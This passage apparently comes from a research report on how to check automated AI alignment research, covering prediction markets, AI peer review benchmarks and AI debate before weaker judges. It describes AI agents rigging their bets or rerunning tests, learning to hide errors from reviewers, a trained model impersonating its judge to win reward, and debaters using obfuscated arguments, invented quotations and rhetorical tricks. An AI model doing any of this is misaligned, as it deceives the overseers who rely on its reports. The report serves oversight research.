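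Manipulators can also take large losses. A trader who pushes an honest forecast of 0.80 down to 0.05 loses about 1.9 if the final report returns to 0.80, more than eleven times what the honest trader in the earlier example earned. But the flat fee protects some manipulators from such losses. In a market that averages 145 traders and pays the last 45 a flat fee, each trader has about a 27% chance of receiving the fee, whatever they report.

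The mechanism only partly answers the objection, because even a few manipulators change which report earns an honest trader the most. Suppose honest traders would finish at 0.80 and manipulators at 0.05. If there is a 20% chance that a manipulator reports last, the expected final report is 0.65. An honest trader who knows this, and whose own estimate is 0.80, earns the most by reporting 0.65. Later traders may also mistake the manipulators' reports for real evidence, which would distort the result even when an honest trader reports last.

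Srinivasan and colleagues mention that an organiser could place *k* trusted traders at the end, which would solve much of this problem if such people exist. The organiser could also combine the mechanism with random audits. If real tests settle one question in ten, and traders cannot tell which, false reports become risky again. This would help with claims that are expensive but possible to test.

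For a claim that nobody can test, the reference trader may not know more than the others. If a model is hiding its aims and every trader has missed it, the final report will be wrong, and the market will reward everyone who made the same mistake. At best, the price is a forecast of what well-informed traders will come to believe.

### Markets full of similar AI traders

AI traders could read every paper and would cost very little to run, so a company could open a market on each of the 150 or so methods that a team of AARs tries for a single fault. Traders could bet on whether a method will close, in a single run, at least 30% of the gap on a benchmark that no AAR has used. Each market would resolve within days.

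If the traders are copies of one model, however, adding more of them contributes little. The majority of eleven independent traders who are each right 70% of the time will be right about 92% of the time, but eleven copies that reason identically from the same evidence will all agree and be right only 70% of the time. In a self-resolving market, the price would also become far too extreme. If five copies report the same clue and each treats the earlier reports as independent evidence, the forecast climbs from 50% to about 99%, when the evidence justifies only 70%. Requiring 45 later traders also serves no purpose if they have no new information.

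Using models from different companies should help, but it does not guarantee independent errors. Bansal and colleagues tested five models from four developers, and all five underestimated large changes. For a real change of two standard deviations, the best model predicted about 1.2 and the worst about 0.5. A market of these five models would probably undervalue the most effective methods. Encouragingly, their predictions were no more optimistic for their own ideas than for those of other models.

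AARs could also influence the outcomes they bet on. An agent that has bet against a rival's method could implement it poorly, and one that has bet on its own method could rerun the test until the method passed. The psychology markets barred people from betting on replications they were carrying out. The same rule would exclude the agents that run and score the test, but it would be harder to enforce if those agents and the traders were copies of the same model, because they might favour the same outcome without communicating.

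Banning the AAR that invented a method from betting on it would remove the trader with the most information about it. A compromise would be to let the AAR bet only in favour of its method, and only after the system has frozen the code and handed the test to a separate evaluator. The AAR could then not profit if the method failed, or rerun the test to improve its chances.

### A market in scientific ideas

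Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, propose markets of this kind for science as a whole. The team, at Google DeepMind, argues that AI systems will soon generate far more hypotheses than laboratories can test. Their plan has four stages:

1. An AI agent registers a fingerprint of its idea and experimental plan on a permanent public record, which proves when it had the idea.
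2. Other agents stake credits for computing time on whether the idea is sound and practical, and their bets set a price.
3. A laboratory buys a licence to test the idea.
4. If the test succeeds, a program automatically pays the agent that proposed it.

Manipulation takes little effort when agents can easily copy themselves. One developer could create thousands of traders under different names and push up the price of its own ideas, so a limit based on the share of manipulators gives little protection. Tomašev and colleagues want institutions to verify who is behind each agent, require deposits, and give more influence to agents with a good reputation. They also warn that agents built on similar models may all favour the same ideas.

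The automatic payment depends on somebody reporting the result truthfully. The proposal calls for laboratory instruments that sign their measurements cryptographically, so that nobody can alter the readings afterwards. This would show where the data came from, but a signed reading from a contaminated sample is still wrong. The market would also hold back part of the inventor's income until an independent laboratory had replicated the finding. The agents checking the work would not know whose idea it was or what other checkers had found, which would make it harder for them to collude.

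No experiment has tested the proposal, and the evidence for its second stage is mixed. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rajtmajer's group as a sign that varied AI agents can predict replications accurately. In the SCORE results that the same group published in 2026, the machine systems, including a market of bots, failed to predict which claims would replicate. Those bots were much simpler than today's language models, so a new trial might go better, but it won't necessarily.

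Tomašev and colleagues also accept that such a market suits ideas that a laboratory can test quickly. The value of a theoretical advance may become clear only after decades, so traders would favour bets that pay out sooner. The team suggests rewarding such work once people can see what it led to. Someone would still have to judge how much each idea had contributed, and the team acknowledges that no objective measure of this exists.

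## Review by experts and by AI models

Scientists are still the main judges of how much an idea contributes to science. In peer review, an editor sends a paper to a few experts, who list its problems, score it and recommend whether to accept it. Funders review proposals in much the same way, before the work is done. Review doesn't depend on a future outcome, so it can cover every kind of novel claim, including judgements of value.

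Review is slow, however, and AI systems are making the queue longer. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system called FARS that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. Many developers of such systems therefore use AI models as reviewers too.

### What a reader can catch

Suppose a paper reports that a new training method cut a model's lies from 40% of its answers to 10.3% on a test of 200 questions, and concludes that the model is now honest. A careful reader can find several problems without running any experiments. The conclusion is much broader than the test. The paper doesn't compare the model with one that received the same amount of ordinary training, which might have helped just as much. Each question counts for 0.5%, so a single run of the test can't produce 10.3%.

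The same reader cannot tell that the test questions were in the training data, that the scoring program counted refusals as honest answers, or that the 40% came from a different model. To find those errors, someone has to run the code or trace the numbers through the logs. Kong and colleagues point out that AI-generated code can run smoothly while implementing the wrong algorithm. If the paper describes the correct algorithm, a reviewer who sees only the text cannot detect the error.

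### Papers that passed automated review

In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) gave six AI research systems specifications based on eight outstanding papers from the ICML 2025 conference. Most of the systems ran on models that are now badly out of date, such as GPT-4o, so the results are better evidence about reviewers than about AI research. The systems produced 45 manuscripts, eight of them too short to review. Three AI reviewers from a 2025 conference for AI scientists assessed the other 37, of which 10 were accepted.

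Each of those 10 then went to three human reviewers, most of whom had reviewed for leading conferences. They mostly gave scores between "borderline reject" and "reject", and 59% of their reviews noted fabricated or unsupported claims. (No whole number out of 30 reviews comes to 59%, but 17 out of 29 does, so one review may be missing.)

The human reviewers knew that AI systems had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. They also saw only the accepted papers, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers rejected any good ones. Human and AI overall scores correlated at only 0.29, but with ten papers the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. The correlations were higher for soundness (0.77) and significance (0.84). The AI reviewers may therefore have been able to rank the papers to some extent, even though their threshold for acceptance was too low.

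The human reviewers probably missed problems as well. One of the systems, CycleResearcher, cannot run experiments, so any experimental results in its papers were invented. Yet only 33% of the reviews of its papers noted fabricated or unsupported claims, the lowest share for any system with an accepted paper. Gaddipati and colleagues did not check the experiments behind any manuscript. The 59% is the share of reviews in which a reader noticed a problem, so the share of papers with problems could be higher.

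Other developers have had similar trouble with AI reviewers. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a study in which AI reviewers gave a system's papers an average of 6.1 out of 10 and people gave them 3.8. They also cite results for AI-Researcher, another of the six systems, in which AI judges considered between 14% and 82% of its papers comparable to the human originals, depending on the model used as judge.

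According to audits that Ding and colleagues cite, AI reviewers overrate papers written by language models and mark down critical statements and warnings about risk. An AI system that listed the weaknesses of its safety research could therefore score lower than one that left them out.

### Looking for a fatal flaw

An ordinary reviewer weighs a paper's strengths against its weaknesses. A reviewer with an adversarial brief has a narrower job, which is to find an error that would overturn the main conclusion. The reviewer should have to state where the error is and how someone else could confirm it. A third person then needs to check only the objection, which usually takes less time than checking the whole paper. (If another AI system defends the paper, this becomes a form of debate.)

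Payment can encourage reviewers to look hard, but it also affects how many false alarms they raise. Suppose a company pays $500 for every fatal flaw it confirms, and the reviewer forfeits a $100 deposit if the objection is wrong. On average, the reviewer profits from reporting any suspicion with more than a one-in-six chance of being right. With a $500 deposit, the chance has to be above one in two, so the company gets fewer false alarms but misses more real flaws.

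If the reviewer finds nothing, the company needs to know how often that reviewer misses flaws. It can measure this by planting known errors in some papers. Suppose 30% of papers have a fatal flaw and reviewers never raise false alarms. A clean report from a reviewer who catches 80% of planted errors lowers the chance of a flaw to 8%. If the reviewer catches only 20%, the chance is still 26%. These figures hold only if real errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

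In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether stricter instructions make AI models better at rejecting flawed research plans. They started with 35,209 submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR, kept those whose reviewers were fairly confident and agreed closely on soundness, and left out papers with middling scores. A model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan without the results. This produced 1,099 proposals, 641 of them sound and 458 flawed according to the original reviewers.

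Under ordinary instructions, 12 AI models accepted an average of 74.0% of the flawed proposals. When Ho and colleagues told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, this false pass rate fell to 19.9%, but the models also rejected most of the sound proposals. The last column of the table shows what share of the accepted proposals would be sound if 200 out of 1,000 submitted proposals were sound.

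| Reviewer and instructions | Flawed proposals accepted | Sound proposals accepted | Share of accepted proposals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, ordinary | 74.0% | 91.8% | 24% |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 19.9% | 36.2% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 35.4% | 74.6% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0% | 0% | None accepted |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 71.8% | 97.2% | 25% |
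| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 27.8% | 66.4% | 37% |

Strict instructions made Claude Opus 4.6 a noticeably better filter, but they made GPT-5.4 useless because it rejected everything. For most models, the instructions mainly changed how much evidence a proposal needed to pass and did little to help the model tell good plans from bad ones. A true adversarial brief might work better because it requires the model to identify a specific error that someone can confirm, rather than only justify a verdict, as these models did.

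The labels are also imperfect, because the ICLR reviewers had read the full papers and may have marked some down for problems that were not visible in the plan. To check this, 12 machine learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models still accepted 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged to be flawed. However, only one researcher judged each proposal, and the models are older than today's best.

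### Choosing between safety proposals

A sound experiment can still waste time if the answer doesn't matter. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge the value of alignment research by asking them to predict which of two research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

The team began with 93 proposals that people had written for a four-month research fellowship at Anthropic. For each one, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have motivated it. One such question was what research would help when defences against prompt injection score well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks. The model then wrote many proposals in answer to the questions, and several rounds of filtering left 135 proposals for 45 questions.

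Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals. Four of them scored the three proposals for each question from 1 to 5 and recorded how confident they were. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often one researcher's preference matched those of the two people in the other pair.

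| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The headline result is a rise from 53% to 68%, but discussion alone did not produce it. Across all judgements, agreement was slightly lower after the discussions than before, and close to chance both times. Agreement was clearly higher only for judgements in which researchers were still confident after discussion. The 68% figure is based on 65 comparisons, so its margin of error is more than ten points either way.

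The discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix these mistakes, but it is less likely to settle differences in what researchers expected to happen in an experiment (23%) or in how they weighed importance, novelty and practicality (21%).

For the final benchmark, the team kept pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. A pair could include proposals for different questions because the researchers had scored everything on the same scale. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 resulting pairs, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

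Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of the labels. In many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so they combined scores from different people, which probably makes the estimate slightly too low. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs that could be compared directly. But the team had kept only pairs with a confident judgement and a large gap, so these are the easy cases.

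The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, with a margin of error of about ten points. It scored 48% when it did less reasoning. Every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at the time on general tests of AI agents. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, too few to rank the models reliably.

Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs with proposals for different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it matched only about four of the labels on the other 18 pairs, whose proposals were for the same question. The researchers were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models saw the same guidelines but often focused on this anyway, and hiding the question improved their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Part of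 the gap between models and people may therefore come from models using the wrong criterion, which should be easier to fix than poor judgement.

### Ten minutes per proposal

Readers of the study objected that neither the people nor the models had made a serious attempt to judge the proposals. Each researcher had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals alone and another 60 minutes to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal in total. A real funding decision might involve reading the related papers and trying a small experiment. The models wrote, on average, at most a few thousand tokens (short pieces of text) per judgement and could not search the web.

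Another objection was that the researchers discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models didn't. Without discussion, the researchers did not clearly beat chance either. The results therefore show only that models did worse than confident researchers who had talked to a partner, not worse than researchers in general. The team replied that a reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a scripted discussion. That is plausible for Fable 5, but it was the only model that improved with longer reasoning both when comparing pairs and when scoring proposals one at a time, so discussion might still help the others.

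### When experts share a mistake

A benchmark like TASTE measures agreement with experts rather than correctness. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and each expert independently picks it 87% of the time. Two experts will then agree on about 77% of pairs, and a model that always picked the better proposal would match 87% of one expert's labels.

Now suppose that in 30 of 100 pairs, all the experts share a false belief that leads them to choose the worse proposal. In the other 70, each expert is right 80% of the time, independently. Any two experts then agree on all of the first 30 pairs and about 48 of the rest, or 78% in total, but each is right on only 56%. A perfect model would match only 56% of an expert's labels, while a model that copied the experts' false belief could match many more.

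The agreement rate is almost the same in both cases, so it can't show which is closer to the truth. Adding more experts who hold the same belief wouldn't help. The ten researchers in TASTE all came from two AI safety organisations, and Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their views may not be typical of the field. Recruiting people with different backgrounds would expose some shared mistakes, but it would also lower agreement and make the benchmark look worse.

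### Judging ideas by what happened next

Later events can provide labels that don't depend on a reviewer's opinion of a proposal. Citations are the easiest to collect, and some benchmarks use how many a paper gets or how quickly it gets them. In a small test on 38 reinforcement learning papers, leading models from late 2025 were poor at predicting how quickly citations would accumulate. But citations are an imperfect measure of importance, because researchers also cite papers that are fashionable, easy to build on or wrong in an interesting way. A safety result that only a few companies can use may get few citations even if it is very important.

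*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored more than 90,000 AI proposals by how closely they matched work published in 2026. Six models wrote the proposals after reading the literature up to 2025. The models usually picked the right broad directions but were much worse at anticipating the concrete approaches. Scoring proposals this way has the same weakness as expert labels, because a good idea that the whole field overlooked counts as a failure.

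Running the experiments is a better test. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model. At least two of 24 human experts also attempted each problem, and the best of their attempts was the baseline. A model that reached the baseline result with half the computing power counted as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

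The results differ sharply from those on TASTE, but the two benchmarks test different skills. In TasteVal, the model is given a problem and can recover from a bad guess after seeing the result. In TASTE, the model has to judge from a description whether a problem is worth working on, with no feedback. A model could be excellent at improving a score but unable to judge whether the score matters.

People who carry out proposals also find problems that reviewers missed. Si, Hashimoto and Yang tested this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) by having researchers carry out both AI-generated and human ideas. Reviewers' scores fell more after execution for the AI ideas than for the human ones. Kong and colleagues also warn that generated ideas can look promising but prove weaker when implemented. This may be because language models are good at writing convincing proposals, which raises scores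 without making the experiment more likely to work.

Reviewing only the proposals would therefore tend to overrate AI ideas. A funder could correct for this by carrying out a random sample of proposals from each source and measuring how far their scores fall. If AI ideas typically lose two points and human ideas lose one, the funder can subtract those amounts before comparing new proposals. The funder would need to update the correction regularly, because a new model may write better or produce better ideas.

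### Training against the reviewer

Automated alignment researchers (AARs) can produce far more proposals than a company can test, and even a weak reviewer can help sort them. In the example based on SoundnessBench, one strict reviewer raised the share of sound proposals from 20% to 37% but discarded a third of the sound ones, which matters less when there are plenty to choose from. A reviewer that identifies a missing control before an expensive run can save a lot of computing time, and a person can usually confirm the objection quickly.

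The danger grows when developers use reviewers' scores to train the AARs. Suppose the AARs write 1,000 papers, 200 of which contain a serious error, and the reviewers catch 160 of the errors and miss 40. Training on the scores teaches the AARs to avoid the kinds of error that reviewers catch, but not the kinds they miss. If the next 1,000 papers contain only 10 errors that reviewers catch but still 40 that they miss, reviewers will pass 40 of the 50 flawed papers. The false pass rate will have risen from 20% to 80%, even though fewer papers contain errors.

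The AARs may also learn to hide errors instead of fixing them. If they disguise 30 of the 160, the reviewers still reject 10 papers but now accept 70 bad ones. The company's review records would look the same in both cases, with a rejection rate of 1%.

These numbers are only an illustration, and the evidence that training against research reviewers has this effect is indirect. As described earlier, AARs have found unexpected ways to raise their benchmark scores. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is his impression rather than the result of a controlled comparison.

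A company can look for hidden errors by having people rerun a random sample of the accepted papers and keeping the results out of training. In the example, about 4% of accepted papers are bad if the AARs fixed their visible errors, and about 7% if they disguised some of them. A sample of 50 would probably contain at least one bad paper in either case, but telling 4% from 7% would take more than 200 reruns. Reruns would also miss a mistaken view of what makes a model safe if the reviewers and the AARs share it, because the code would still run correctly and the numbers would match.

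## Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge

People could catch more errors in AI research if a second AI system looked for them and explained what it found. But the second system may also be wrong or dishonest, so the first needs a chance to reply. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this exchange into a game. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise AI work that they could not judge unaided. It works like this:

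1. Two equally capable AI systems receive a question and give opposite answers.
2. They take turns making short statements, and each tries to expose a flaw in the other's case.
3. They narrow the dispute until it concerns a step simple enough for the judge to check.
4. The judge, who knows less than either system, picks a winner.
5. Developers train both systems to win.

The method relies on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this is true.

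A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. The best first move in Go depends on a vast number of possible continuations, but a beginner can watch two experts play one game and see who wins. Similarly, a debate between strong opponents gives the judge some evidence about all the arguments they did not make.

### What a limited judge can decide

A method takes polynomial time if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. A judge limited to such methods can answer only fairly easy questions alone. With one AI system supplying answers, the judge can also decide questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Irving and colleagues proved that if two systems debate and both play perfectly, the same judge can decide any question in PSPACE, a much broader class made up of the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial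 amount of memory, however long it takes.

Suppose one system, the defender, claims there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. The defender has to say how many are below 500 and how many are above. The two counts must add up to 169, so at least one is wrong, and the other system, the critic, points to it. The defender then splits that half in two, and so on. After about ten rounds, the two systems disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Checking a claimed count of the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ this way would take only about 100 rounds.

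The judge may not have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a calculation with *s* steps, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps.

These theorems assume perfect play, meaning that the critic always knows which half contains the error, even if finding out would take longer than the age of the universe. They also assume that the judge never makes a mistake on the last small question, and that the original question contains everything that determines its answer. This last condition holds for questions about prime numbers but not for most research claims. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as analogies.

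### From a headline to one control experiment

Suppose an automated alignment researcher (AAR) reports that a new training method reduces deception. One AI system defends the report and another attacks it.

| Claim in dispute | What the defender offers | What the critic objects |
|---|---|---|
| The method reduces deception | The model lied in 30% of test answers before training and 12% after | Any extra training might have done the same |
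| The method caused the drop | A control model had the same amount of ordinary training and still lied in 29% | The control had much less training |
| Both models had equal training | The paper gives 2,000 steps for each | The control run stopped after 600 |

At this point the judge needs evidence, because no argument can show how long the control run lasted. The judge has to open the training log and check that it belongs to the right run. If the log is missing, someone has to run the control again. Irving and colleagues make the same point about a coin toss, which nobody can usefully debate if the coin stays hidden.

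If the log shows 2,000 steps, the defender wins, but the judge has learned only that this objection fails. The win supports the headline claim only to the extent that a capable critic would have raised a better objection if there were one. The critic could instead have argued that the test doesn't measure deception. That dispute might end with the question of whether a lie told in an invented scenario is a good guide to lies told in real work, which no one can settle by checking a log.

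For empirical claims, debate mainly helps identify which check matters most. It can save the judge from reading the whole report, but someone still has to do the check.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe trials of debate with human debaters and judges, many of them on physics questions. The team fixed several problems. In one, dishonest debaters used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this with AI systems, the rules let an opponent question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute.

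Researchers studying debate could not fix a problem they call obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits a false claim into many steps, at least one of which is wrong, and neither debater can tell which.

When a number is the product of two enormous primes, a quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater says that such a number is prime. It divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but to identify it, the honest one would have to find the factor, which could take more computing than is feasible. If it picks a range at random, it has one chance in 1,000 of being right.

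Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, but they give a general method for constructing less obvious ones. The debater repeatedly picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in 1,000. The debater therefore almost certainly has at least one false premise to build on, but doesn't know which subclaim it is.

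A judge cannot reject every long argument, because honest arguments can be long too. One honest physics argument already had about 30 steps when the debaters had expanded less than half of them. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps and the judge is 99% sure of each, the judge should be only 37% sure of the conclusion.

### Doubly efficient debate

One reply, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to make the defender write out the full argument, with every step in a form that a person could check. The critic looks for a bad step, and the judge examines only that one. An obfuscated argument no longer works, because no step relies on a large amount of unwritten reasoning.

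The honest side needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument gets. The team also formalised its main theorem in Lean, the proof checker discussed earlier.

The drawback is that a written argument that people can check may be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains. The system may reach an answer quickly using patterns it has learned from millions of examples.

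### Prover–estimator debate

Another reply lets the honest side admit that it doesn't know where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two systems different jobs:

1. The prover splits its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, and for each combination of them.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
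4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can answer.

Suppose the prover makes a false claim that depends on ten subclaims. One subclaim is false, but neither system can identify it. The estimator rates the main claim as false and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent if exactly one is false. If the prover bets that one of these probabilities is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing from obfuscation.

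But a dishonest estimator can use the same trick against a true claim. If all ten subclaims are true, the estimator can still give each a 90% chance and reject the conclusion. Its answer on the main claim is then completely wrong, but each subclaim estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, so the honest prover gains very little by exposing the error.

The theorem therefore guarantees a useful reward to honest provers only if their arguments are stable. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of changing. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If a random quarter of them are wrong, each has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion is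 certain to change, so *ρ* is 4.

The honest prover's expected reward is at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the debate. The table shows how quickly this falls in a debate with three levels, where the final bet is worth at most 1.

| Argument used at each level | *ρ* | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the studies support the claim | 4 | 1 in 256 |
| 50 of 99 studies support the claim | 50 | 1 in 6.25 million |
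| The claim needs all of 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 1 in a trillion |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust any argument that depends so precisely on uncertain parts. They also point out that instability makes the method less useful but not less safe, since a dishonest prover still can't expect to gain from it. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the main theorem, which had used a mistaken definition of stability.

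The number of subclaims also has to be small, because the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is 512 for three and about a billion for ten. The protection against false claims holds on average over many questions, so an individual false claim may still win.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that removes that last weakness. The critic wins outright if it shows that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, it picks a subclaim at random, using weights calculated from the structure of the argument. If the defender falsely says that two-thirds of the studies support its claim, it must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the studies it counts as favourable, so picking one of those at random finds an error at least a quarter of the time.

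Each debate over three levels has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false statement that the judge can check. About 190 debates would therefore expose the lie with 95% probability, whereas checking everything would take 970,299 judgements with 99 subclaims at each level. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better without assuming something about how human judgements relate to one another.

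No experiment described here has tested either method on real research. Both methods also assume that the person answers the last question correctly. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies a related approach with a single prover and no opponent.

### Tests with a hidden text

In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, two AI agents revealed a few pixels of an image to try to convince a program which digit it showed. Neither agent could lie about a pixel. With six pixels, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

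In later experiments, judges answered questions about a long passage that they could not see but the debaters could read and quote. The usual comparison was consultancy, in which one AI system argues for a single answer, often while the judge asks it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024), judges did worse with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Khan and colleagues also found that stronger consultants made judges less accurate because the judges agreed with them more often.

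Consultancy is a weak baseline under this rule because half the consultants argue for something false. Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to maths, coding and logic problems that judges could see in full. On these problems, debate's gains over consultancy were smaller, and debate did not consistently beat having judges answer directly.

### Tests where the judge sees the whole problem

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed both advantages by showing the judge the whole problem and not requiring anyone to defend an assigned answer. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the first model defended its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles.

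The table gives the change in the judge's score, which averages its F1 on correct and incorrect solutions.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Debate compared with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
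| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

In the three successful pairs, debate reduced the judge's false pass rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims, for example by testing an input that the critic said would make a program fail. In the other two pairs, the critic and judge were about equally good at recognising wrong solutions, and the judges checked solutions much less often once they had a critic's opinion to summarise.

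This explanation is still tentative because it rests on only five pairs, and the three successful pairs were also the most capable. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave nearly all the benefit with less work.

### Human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for tests on obscure scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read or took part in an exchange involving Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The team arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief about the wider topic.

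Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% is a poor result for a choice between two statements. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates, so the 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The nine-point gap between debate and consultancy in final accuracy could also be due to chance.

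Combining judges' answers helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's answers and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups were right 65.3% of the time. Discussion after the debate barely helped.

The results for AI judges were mixed. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% when judging directly to 90.4% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B did clearly worse after debates, falling from 72.3% to 47.5%.

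A debater's style can also change the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side used tricks such as jargon, extra length or fallacies, which shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The study used only tricks that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so an average trick may have a smaller effect.

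### Training against a weaker judge

In most of these experiments the debaters were not specially trained to debate, although the original proposal depends on such training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested it on competition maths problems. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote solutions, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as judge and rewarded the ones it believed were correct. In the debate version, the first model also wrote short critiques of its solutions and earned a reward for a critique when the judge rejected the solution.

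Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge or a critic in about 90% of its solutions. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap between the last two figures, by the measure used for the weak-to-strong experiments.

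Accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. This is the more useful result because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critics also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, they won almost every time by writing at great length. The team limited critiques to 150 words, which leaves little room to explain a subtle error. Critics invented quotations when facing a deliberately weakened judge, but giving the defender a rebuttal made up for much of the judge's weakness. In a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues attribute to Wells and colleagues (2026), solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

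In a further test, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but, discouragingly, was slow to learn how to persuade the judge of the truth.

### A missing text is not an open question

In the hidden-text experiments, the text contained the answer and the debaters could quote it. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too, which suggests that some of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than judging it better.

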